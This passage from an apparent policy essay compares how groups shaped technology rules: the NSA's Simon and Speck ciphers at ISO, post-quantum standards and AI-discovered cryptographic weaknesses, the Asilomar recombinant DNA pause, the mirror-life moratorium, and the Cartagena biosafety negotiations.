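The American delegation raised the idea in October 2014, and drafts began to circulate in 2015. National experts discuss drafts at ISO meetings, and countries vote on them between meetings. About two-thirds of the votes must be in favor, not counting abstentions, and ISO's definition of consensus also requires that no important party maintain its opposition on a substantive issue. In the first round of comments, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected. Two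 of the NSA's designers became the editors of the draft, so they were in charge of answering objections to their own work.

Many of those objections had nothing to do with spying. Tech Monitor pointed out that ISO already recognised two ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters that it was fair to question whether anyone needed more. The smallest versions of Simon and Speck encrypted data in blocks so short that they were open to known attacks. The NSA had also published the ciphers without a design rationale, the document in which designers list the attacks they tried and explain their choices. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, an NSA designer argued that writing one was not the designers' job.

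After Dual_EC_DRBG, every gap in the explanation looked suspicious. "I don't trust the designers," the Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman told Reuters. A German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned", and asked how companies and citizens could rely on a source that had so recently compromised an ISO standard. In their conference talk *A Statement on Standardization*, Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin (2017) proposed that cryptographers publicly declare that the involvement of intelligence agencies with a history of subversion harms standards. Their list of ciphers then before ISO also included one from the FSB, Russia's security service.

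The NSA made concessions slowly, dropping the smaller versions and, in 2017, circulating a 22-page paper on the design. The argument then turned to the number of rounds. A cipher repeats a simple operation over many rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking it with fewer rounds. If they can break 70 rounds out of 100, the cipher has a security margin of 30 percent. The NSA's paper put the margins at around 30 percent on average and never below 25. Delegates who used the paper's figures calculated margins below 25 percent for about half of the versions, and no more than about 18 percent for any version of Speck. The editors replied that the delegates had misunderstood, and later halved one of the estimates without showing the analysis behind either number.

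They also refused to say whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, or whether it knew of others. The NSA did attest that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, but delegates who remembered Dual_EC_DRBG put little trust in that assurance.

In early 2017, 15 countries approved the draft, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained, which left it one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Later that year the strongest versions narrowly passed by 15 to 7, with Japan, Germany and Israel among those against, but opposition continued and the working group called another ballot, which fell short at 14 to 8. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained. The working group said the project was cancelled because it did not sufficiently understand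 the ciphers' security and the designers had refused requests for more information. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality.

Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from delegates who opposed the NSA, including Ashur and Luykx, so their description of its conduct may be too harsh. The ballot results are harder to dispute. The NSA's side had more votes than its opponents in all three ballots on the draft, though not in Wuhan. Many countries had nobody able to judge a cipher, and more than half abstained in the first ballot. A small group of countries with expert delegates used ISO's consensus rules to stop the proposal. Asking questions that the NSA would not answer was enough, so none of them needed to match its abilities.

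Several experts doubted that there was a back door. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, thought it unlikely. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported Simon and Speck, pointed out that nobody had broken them, although he accepted that trust in American officials at standards meetings was "non-existent". The ciphers also offer few places to hide a back door, because they consist of a handful of simple operations and have nothing like the two unexplained points in Dual_EC_DRBG. Academics had studied them for years. The NSA had also certified the largest version for the American government's own national security systems, so a back door there would have put those systems at risk, though this argument is weaker for the smaller versions.

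It is hard to say how much of the defeat was due to distrust, because there was also no pressing need for the ciphers. If manufacturers had badly wanted them, a few more countries might have voted yes. But the NSA could have removed the main stated objection by publishing its analysis, and countries would probably have accepted less published analysis from a designer with a better reputation.

The agency did get both ciphers into ISO standards for radio tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses use to track goods. ISO published separate standards for using Simon and Speck in these tags in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The agency had less success outside that niche. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, and the developers of the Linux operating system had added it for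 that purpose. After an outcry, Google designed an alternative, and the Linux developers removed Speck before the end of the year.

### Post-quantum standards and China's separate effort

NIST had meanwhile gone back to the method that worked for AES. Most of the internet relies on the RSA algorithm and elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on keys and sign data, and a large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could break both. In 2016 NIST invited designs for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by a quantum one. It received 82 entries from 25 countries.

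Outsiders again did much of the checking. In 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher in Zurich, broke the finalist Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rest on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and both came mainly from researchers at European universities and IBM's laboratory in Zurich.

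The NSA adopted these designs instead of promoting its own. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the agency's rules for national security systems allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends them too, and Chrome, Apple's iMessage and the messaging service Signal began using ML-KEM or the design behind it without waiting for a legal deadline. Some distrust remains. In 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who had worked on several entries, sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency also recommends two designs that NIST did not choose.

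China is pursuing its own post-quantum algorithms. Chinese researchers entered the NIST competition, but Chinese law already requires state-approved cryptography in many important systems, and the government has its own family of ciphers. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited cryptographers from around the world to propose new post-quantum algorithms. If that produces a national standard, companies selling in China will probably have to support it alongside NIST's. This is the outcome Drezner expected when two large markets disagree. An open process can win over sceptical allies, but a rival government with a big enough market can still reject the result, and Dual_EC_DRBG gives China a reason to do so.

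### The curves the NSA could not explain

In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic settled one of the oldest suspicions about the NSA. To define an elliptic curve, designers need some starting numbers. To show that they didn't pick these for a bad purpose, they can run an arbitrary "seed" through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably. The precaution fails if someone secretly tries a vast number of seeds until one gives a weak curve. The NSA supplied, without explanation, the seeds for a set of curves that NIST adopted in 2000, including P-256, which became one of the most widely used in the world. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency's record with Dual_EC_DRBG made people more suspicious.

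The best available explanation for the ECDSA curve seeds had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, hashed a joke sentence and then forgot it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model traced the seeds to timestamps. Someone at the NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998 and used its output.

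Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result with his own code. In 2017 Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have planted a weak curve, but their method needed about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds to choose from. Valsorda (2026) calculates in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years, it would have had barely 2<sup>30</sup> seeds, a trillion times fewer. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others, but Valsorda's estimate already makes a generous allowance for that.

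This suspicion hurt the NSA less than the Simon and Speck affair did. Anthropic's researchers write that most experts already trusted the curves, and P-256 never went out of use. But Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography, and it gave people one more reason to prefer Bernstein's rival curve, Curve25519. The agency could have avoided this with almost no effort by publishing its procedure in 2000. By the time people pressed for an explanation, those involved had forgotten what they did.

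### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Seven weeks later, P-256 came into doubt for a different reason. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, the White House cyber office and the American cybersecurity agency CISA saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

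Neither the companies nor the government named the algorithms. Valsorda inferred from the methods the NSA told people to replace that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He included Curve25519, in which the NSA had no part, so the origin of the seeds would not explain the weakness. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can fall well short of a practical attack. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not give all the details.

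Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year. In July it attacked HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST contest for digital signatures, and its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* gives full technical details and working code. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports that the company told HAWK's developers before publishing. On 30 November Anthropic published a result on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which outside cryptographers judged interesting but harmless in practice. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, presumably because the weak systems were protecting real traffic.

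A capability lead clearly gave the two companies a say over disclosure, because nobody else could publish weaknesses that only they knew about. But they shared that say with the government, reporting the weaknesses "promptly" and consulting officials closely on what to disclose and when. The joint statement does not make clear who would have prevailed if the companies and the government had disagreed.

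The government may also want more control over the next discovery. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial use of AI in this area, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Soghoian writes that the proposals included giving the NSA a "first look" at findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If the proposals become rules, these companies' lead in AI will have brought them closer supervision as well as access to officials.

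Their lead over other researchers may also be short. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so neither could have kept them secret for long alone, and they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States also do research. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. That is a reasonable question given the agency's history, but only people with access to classified information can answer it.

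The effect on the agenda was large. Shumow and Ferguson published a warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and waited six years for NIST to act. In December 2026, within days of the first public notice, the American and British governments and eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were urging everyone to move. The companies' standing with officials probably helped, but they also had actual weaknesses to report, while Shumow and Ferguson could show only that a back door was possible.

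ISO's delegates had refused to accept ciphers that the NSA had designed and would not explain. In 2026 people acted on findings they could not inspect, but the NSA was asking them to replace old methods with new ones that cryptographers from many countries had spent years trying to break in public. Someone who distrusts both the NSA and the AI companies can therefore still switch to ML-KEM with few misgivings. The companies' discovery changed how urgently people needed the new standards, but it gave the companies no part in writing them.

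Anthropic and OpenAI have even less control over the timetable. They can set dates only for their own systems, which they plan to move to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, an executive order earlier in 2026 had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. NIST says it will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the old methods. Websites may face an earlier deadline. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. If that is right, many sites will have to replace their certificates by then, even if no one has told them what the AI models found.

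## Biologists who halted their own experiments

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that had only just become possible. Several of the eleven had invented the methods involved. They used their lead to ask for limits on their own work, and their colleagues agreed to wait. The NSA and Huawei, by contrast, had wanted others to adopt their designs.

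The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and many leave ends that stick to any other piece cut the same way. A biologist can use these enzymes to splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome, and then put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the frog gene every time it divides, so a flask soon holds billions of copies.

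Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. This bacterium lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Nobody knew whether *E. coli* carrying tumour virus genes could spread cancer from person to person if a laboratory worker swallowed some. Berg dropped the plan after other scientists objected, among them Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn two years later that people asking for plasmids were planning the same kind of experiment. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid they wanted, could refuse to send it, but that would not keep it from them for long, since any laboratory with a sample could grow more and pass it on.

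In the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or similar carriers. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They admitted that they were judging potential risk from few experimental data. The signatories included Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had worked out together how to copy genes in bacteria.

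Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Their compliance is a little less remarkable given that few laboratories could do the work in 1974, the halt covered only some uses of the technique, and an international meeting was due early the next year to decide what should follow.

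### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out what they agreed. Most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed only a laboratory coat and a ban on eating, drinking and smoking at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, exit showers, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. Biologists could also weaken the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory, which the participants thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants deferred only a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

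NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened bacteria, and let scientists use a less secure laboratory if they used weaker bacteria. Copying random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with the most thoroughly tested bacteria. A strain qualified for the middle grade only if no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent much of 1975 and 1976 producing a strain that met this standard.

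The guidelines had force because NIH paid for so much of the research, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied a rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. NIH was a gatekeeper in much the same way as Apple is with its root store.

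Private companies didn't need NIH's money, so NIH could not make them follow its guidelines, though they generally said they did so voluntarily. Boyer had co-founded one of these companies, Genentech, two months before the guidelines came out. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, many of which would have covered industry. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones, arguing that the early fears had been exaggerated, and none of the bills passed. The researchers who had first drawn attention to the hazard also had a good deal of power to block legislation, and many of them used it when Congress considered turning the rules into law.

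### Britain's own rules

Britain responded quickly to the American letter. The Medical Research Council told its staff to hold off, and the government asked a committee under the botanist Eric Ashby to assess the technique. British officials had in mind a 1973 accident in which a technician at a London laboratory caught smallpox and two people visiting the patient in the next hospital bed died.

Ashby's committee reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. It concluded that the work should continue with suitable precautions and suggested weakening the bacteria. Berg and his co-organisers cited the report in their summary. Sydney Brenner, a co-organiser and biologist at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, had given evidence to Ashby's committee, and he argued for weakened bacteria at Asilomar. American scientists clearly set the agenda in Britain, but British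 scientists also contributed ideas to the summary.

After that the British and American systems diverged. In 1976 a second committee, led by the public health expert Robert Williams, recommended that a central body advise on proposed experiments. The resulting Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included scientists, trade unionists, managers and members chosen to represent the public. From 1978 anyone planning such experiments in Britain, including companies, had a legal duty to notify the authorities. The government imposed this duty under a general law on safety at work, so it didn't need a new act of Parliament. Britain had set a legal requirement that Congress had not, although American laboratories had led the field from the start.

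The British group also changed how it judged risk. NIH had graded experiments largely by the source of the DNA, on the theory that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more likely to carry something harmful to us. Brenner proposed estimating three things instead: how likely the bacteria were to get into a person, how likely the foreign gene was to work there, and how much damage its product would do. The group adopted his scheme in 1979. Countries writing their first rules could choose between the American and British models, and several borrowed from both.

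The historian Susan Wright's comparison of the two countries, *Molecular Politics* (1994), describes British unions and safety officials as having a formal role in decisions that American scientists and NIH largely made on their own. But both governments loosened their rules from the late 1970s, and Wright attributes much of this to commercial competition. Scientists and companies in each country warned that stricter rules would drive work to the other. If she is right, a country can write its own rules without leading in the technology but may have trouble keeping them much stricter than its competitors'.

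There was also a scientific case for loosening them. In experiments published in 1979, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. None of the accidents that Berg's group feared in 1974 is known to have happened. Wright thinks officials made too much of limited evidence. It's difficult to separate the scientific explanation from the commercial one, because the reassuring results arrived just as the commercial stakes were rising.

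### The people who were not at Asilomar

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the programme. Wright and other critics argue that this reduced the question of who should control a powerful technology to one of laboratory safety, which molecular biologists were best placed to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt.

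Berg later replied that a few days were barely enough to settle the immediate danger, and that a wider agenda would probably have ended without agreement. The meeting was not completely closed either, since lawyers and journalists attended. This is a fair defence of the conference, but a weaker one of the NIH guidelines that followed, which kept the same narrow focus when there was more time. The Asilomar statement had warned that large-scale use in farming and industry might cause serious problems later, and states eventually fought over modified crops in trade talks instead.

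Eminent scientists had little influence if their laboratories did not do recombinant DNA research. Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, warned that moving genes between distant species might have evolutionary effects that no laboratory precaution would prevent. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped reveal the structure of DNA, wanted a much longer halt. Neither changed the guidelines much, which practitioners wrote to address their own questions.

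The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, gained a say in safety rules without any scientific standing. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt to the riskier work while a board of residents studied the question. The board, which included a nurse and a structural engineer, spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council made this law the next month.

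Unlike NIH, the city could bind companies. Residents who had never worked with plasmids wrote a rule for two of the world's leading research universities, and both complied because their buildings were in Cambridge. The residents did depend on NIH's text and on dissenting experts such as Wald. The rule did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1982, and the city became one of the industry's main centres.

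### Mirror life

Fifty years after the Berg letter, another group of biologists asked colleagues not to build mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life mostly uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which are part of DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and other scientists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Combining the two could produce a mirror cell, perhaps in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

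In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Their first concern was the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut and the body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply.

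Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble eating most natural sugars, but some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues, most of whom had been sceptical when they started, could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

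They also considered and rejected the Asilomar remedy of using weakened organisms in sealed laboratories. Even if a weakened mirror bacterium never escaped, others could learn from it how to make one, and removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy. Drugs might protect some people but not whole ecosystems. The benefits looked small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as longer-lasting medicines, without a mirror cell. The group therefore recommended barring research aimed at mirror organisms and preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins, while letting research on individual mirror molecules continue.

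The evidence that mirror cells would be dangerous is incomplete. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but that the evidence on immunity is less certain. Some of the sugar structures that immune systems use to distinguish harmless cells from threats already vary in handedness between species. Researchers could test much of this with mirror molecules, without building a mirror cell, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

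Several of the people who issued the warning had a stake in the research. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had backed related work. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to make a mirror cell but stopped the year before the warning, after studying the risks. In 2025 two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement at a new meeting at Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

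International bodies took up mirror life quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) largely repeated the scientists' case and quoted their central recommendation. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. *GCBR Organization Updates* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association jointly said such organisms should never be created, and that the British government had promised to work on the risk.

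Most of this is agenda-setting. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, which is the nearest thing to an enforceable rule so far. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Ireland found in February 2026 that major scientific bodies had still not imposed a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told him this was disappointing, because a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

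Scientists disagree more about the steps towards a mirror cell, especially building a mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror version could produce mirror drugs cheaply in a test tube, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists regard it as a red line, according to the WHO. Fady could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory has made some of the largest mirror enzymes, was not among the 38 and published a commentary in Nature in 2025. *Mirror Life*, a newsletter article that draws on it, argues that an outright research ban would confuse "a speculative future with the reality of the present". The 38 never proposed to ban work on mirror molecules, so part of this objection doesn't apply to their proposal. It does apply to a ban on mirror ribosomes, and the people closest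 to building one would lose the most from such a ban.

### Did they need to be able to build it?

Neither group had built what it warned against. Berg gave up his tumour virus experiment before doing it, and nobody can yet make a mirror cell. It is less clear whether they needed to be able to build what they warned against. The 1974 signatories had invented the technique, so colleagues could hardly tell them that they didn't understand it. But Pollack, whose objection helped to stop Berg, had not invented it. The 38 together could not have built a mirror bacterium in 2024, though some knew enough to judge how far off it was. Much of their case concerned what the bacterium would do in an animal or a forest, and for that they relied on immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists who had never tried to build a cell.

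In 1992 scientists warned in Science that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, but in 2019 the National Science Foundation was still willing to fund one. The 2024 warning, also in Science, came when the technology was closer, and a 300-page technical report supported it. Some of its authors had also abandoned their own projects, which is good evidence of sincerity that an outsider can't offer. Adamala's years of work towards a mirror cell probably made her warning more persuasive, but would not have done so if she had continued.

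The 2024 group also had an organisation behind it, as Finnemore and Sikkink would have expected of successful norm entrepreneurs. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the group, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop and provides staff for the Carnegie Endowment's policy group. Two of the policy group's four chairs signed the Science article. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting of more than 125 people that the fund helped pay for and two American universities hosted. A well-funded campaign can keep a subject on the agenda without controlling what people conclude. Participants at that meeting set aside whether anyone should ever do such work and discussed how governance could develop alongside the science.

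The scientists also gave up fairly little by stopping in both cases. Berg's colleagues expected to resume within months, and most did. Mirror life was a distant goal for a handful of laboratories, whose staff could move to ordinary synthetic cells or mirror molecules. Neither group faced a rival that was close to finishing and determined to go on. If one appears, the scientists will depend on funders and governments to stop it, as Berg's group depended on NIH, but withholding funds will not stop a company or state that can pay for its own work.

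## Genetically modified crops and the Cartagena Protocol

By the late 1990s, farmers were making commercial use of the gene splicing that biologists had debated at Asilomar. A genetically modified crop carries a gene that scientists have inserted, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. China was the first country to grow such crops commercially, in the early 1990s, according to ISAAA (2000), an organisation that promotes the technology. The United States followed in 1994 with a slow-ripening tomato. *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops* (James, 1999) put the worldwide area of modified crops at 39.9 million hectares, of which the United States had 72 percent, Argentina 17 percent and Canada 10 percent. About half of the American soybean crop was modified, as was about 90 percent of Argentina's. The European Union had a little over 30,000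 hectares of modified crops, nearly all of them in Spain.

The leading growers sold much of their harvest abroad, and grain from many farms mixes in the same silos and ships. An importing country that refused one modified variety could therefore turn away a whole cargo.

Developing countries had wanted an international agreement on imports of genetically modified organisms since the early 1990s, while richer states doubted that one was needed. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed to negotiate a protocol, or supplementary treaty, on moving these organisms across borders. Most of the countries that put the subject on the agenda grew no modified crops.

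Most governments negotiated in groups. The Like-Minded Group, made up of China and most developing countries, wanted exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping any modified organism. The European Union often took its side. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay formed the Miami Group, named after the city where they first met in the summer of 1998, according to *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law review article. They wanted as few restrictions on grain as possible. Egziabher, in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations*, wrote that the Miami Group wanted no regulation at all, but he was not neutral, since he was the Like-Minded Group's chief negotiator. Central and eastern European countries formed a fourth group, and Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland called themselves the Compromise Group.

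Trade explains these groups better than technical ability does. Chile and Uruguay are not on James's list of the twelve countries that grew modified crops in 1999, but they exported farm goods and joined the Miami Group. China had been the first to grow the crops and had the fourth-largest area, but it sided with the importers.

The United States had signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, but Congress had not approved it, so the country could not join the protocol. It still "participated fully in the negotiations", according to the State Department's International Information Programs office. Third World Network, a campaign group hostile to the American position, explained that a non-party could do everything except vote. Being unable to vote did the Americans little harm, because the talks worked by consensus and Canada, which had joined the convention, could speak for the Miami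 Group.

### The collapse at Cartagena

Negotiators from 138 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the treaty. Few delegations liked the chairman's draft, and more than 50 countries recorded objections. Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then tried to settle the remaining issues in a small meeting with four spokesmen for the Like-Minded Group, two for the Miami Group and one for each of the other groups.

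Late in the talks, the European Union proposed a package. Countries would wait until the treaty took effect to decide how the consent procedure should apply to bulk grain. The draft would lose an article the exporters wanted, which protected existing trade agreements, and a clause they disliked, which let importers refuse a crop without full scientific certainty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental talks, reported in its *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999) that every group except the Miami Group accepted the package. Canada, speaking for the group's six exporting countries, said there was no consensus and proposed suspending the meeting, which delayed the treaty by at least a year.

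### The bargains struck in Montreal

Mayr brought the groups back to Montreal in January 2000. Two spokesmen for each group sat at a round table, and he decided who spoke first by pulling coloured toy animals out of a bag. The United States, which grew nearly three-quarters of the world's modified crops, shared its two spokesmen with five other countries. Delegates adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety at 4:50 in the morning on 29 January. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) lists what each group had asked for, so readers can see who won each point.

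The importers got most of what they wanted on advance consent for seeds. The exporting side must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment. That country then has 270 days to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. The exporters won exemptions from this procedure for goods in transit and for organisms kept in a laboratory or similar facility. The protocol also excludes most medicines for humans, an exclusion the European Union was willing to accept.

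The exporters' wording prevailed for bulk grain meant for food, feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. The Like-Minded Group had wanted the full consent procedure for grain too, because kernels on their way to a mill can spill and grow. Under the final text, a country that approves a modified crop for its own market posts the details on a shared website, and importing countries decide under their own laws whether to let the crop in.

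The last dispute was about shipping documents. According to SUNS (2000), a news service on trade and development, Egziabher gathered the Like-Minded Group in the final hours and told them that the Miami Group would accept only documents stating that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. He said that all the other groups, including the Europeans, had agreed, and that there would be no protocol if the Like-Minded Group refused. The group gave way. The wording spared exporters the expense of keeping modified and ordinary grain apart, although the parties promised to work out more detailed requirements within two years.

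The exporters in the Miami Group lost on precaution. They accepted mentions of it in the preamble, the statement of objectives and an annex, but all four of the other groups wanted it in the article on import decisions, where it would have practical effect. The final text lets a country decide on an import even when too little information about possible harm leaves the science uncertain. A matching clause covers bulk grain. The European Union had offered to give up an earlier version of this clause at Cartagena a year before. By holding out, the Miami Group got better terms on grain but lost that concession.

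Neither side got its way on trade law. The exporters feared that countries would use the protocol to evade World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which require scientific support for restrictions on food and plants. Most delegates refused to place the protocol below trade agreements. Negotiators put both positions in the preamble. One sentence preserves every country's existing rights and obligations, and the next states that the protocol is not meant to be subordinate to other agreements. American officials afterwards stressed the first sentence. The European environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, called the result "a breakthrough for international agreements on trade", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission very pleased about Montreal results* (2000).

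The protocol took effect in September 2003, and more than 170 countries have joined. Of the six Miami Group countries, only Uruguay has joined. Staying out gives the other five limited freedom, because an American company shipping maize to a member country must still obey that country's import laws.

### A ruling that Europe could live with

The exporters also turned to the WTO, whose rules were more favorable to them. The European Union had stopped approving new modified crops around 1998, and several member states had banned crops it had already approved. American maize sales to Europe largely disappeared because nobody could guarantee that a cargo contained only approved varieties. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina filed WTO complaints.

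The panel ruled in September 2006. According to USTR's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that Europe had applied a moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which Europe had denied. It also found undue delay in handling 24 of the 27 products named by the complainants, and held that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The three complainants gained something by refusing to join the Cartagena Protocol, because the panel decided that it need not take the protocol into account when they were not parties to it.

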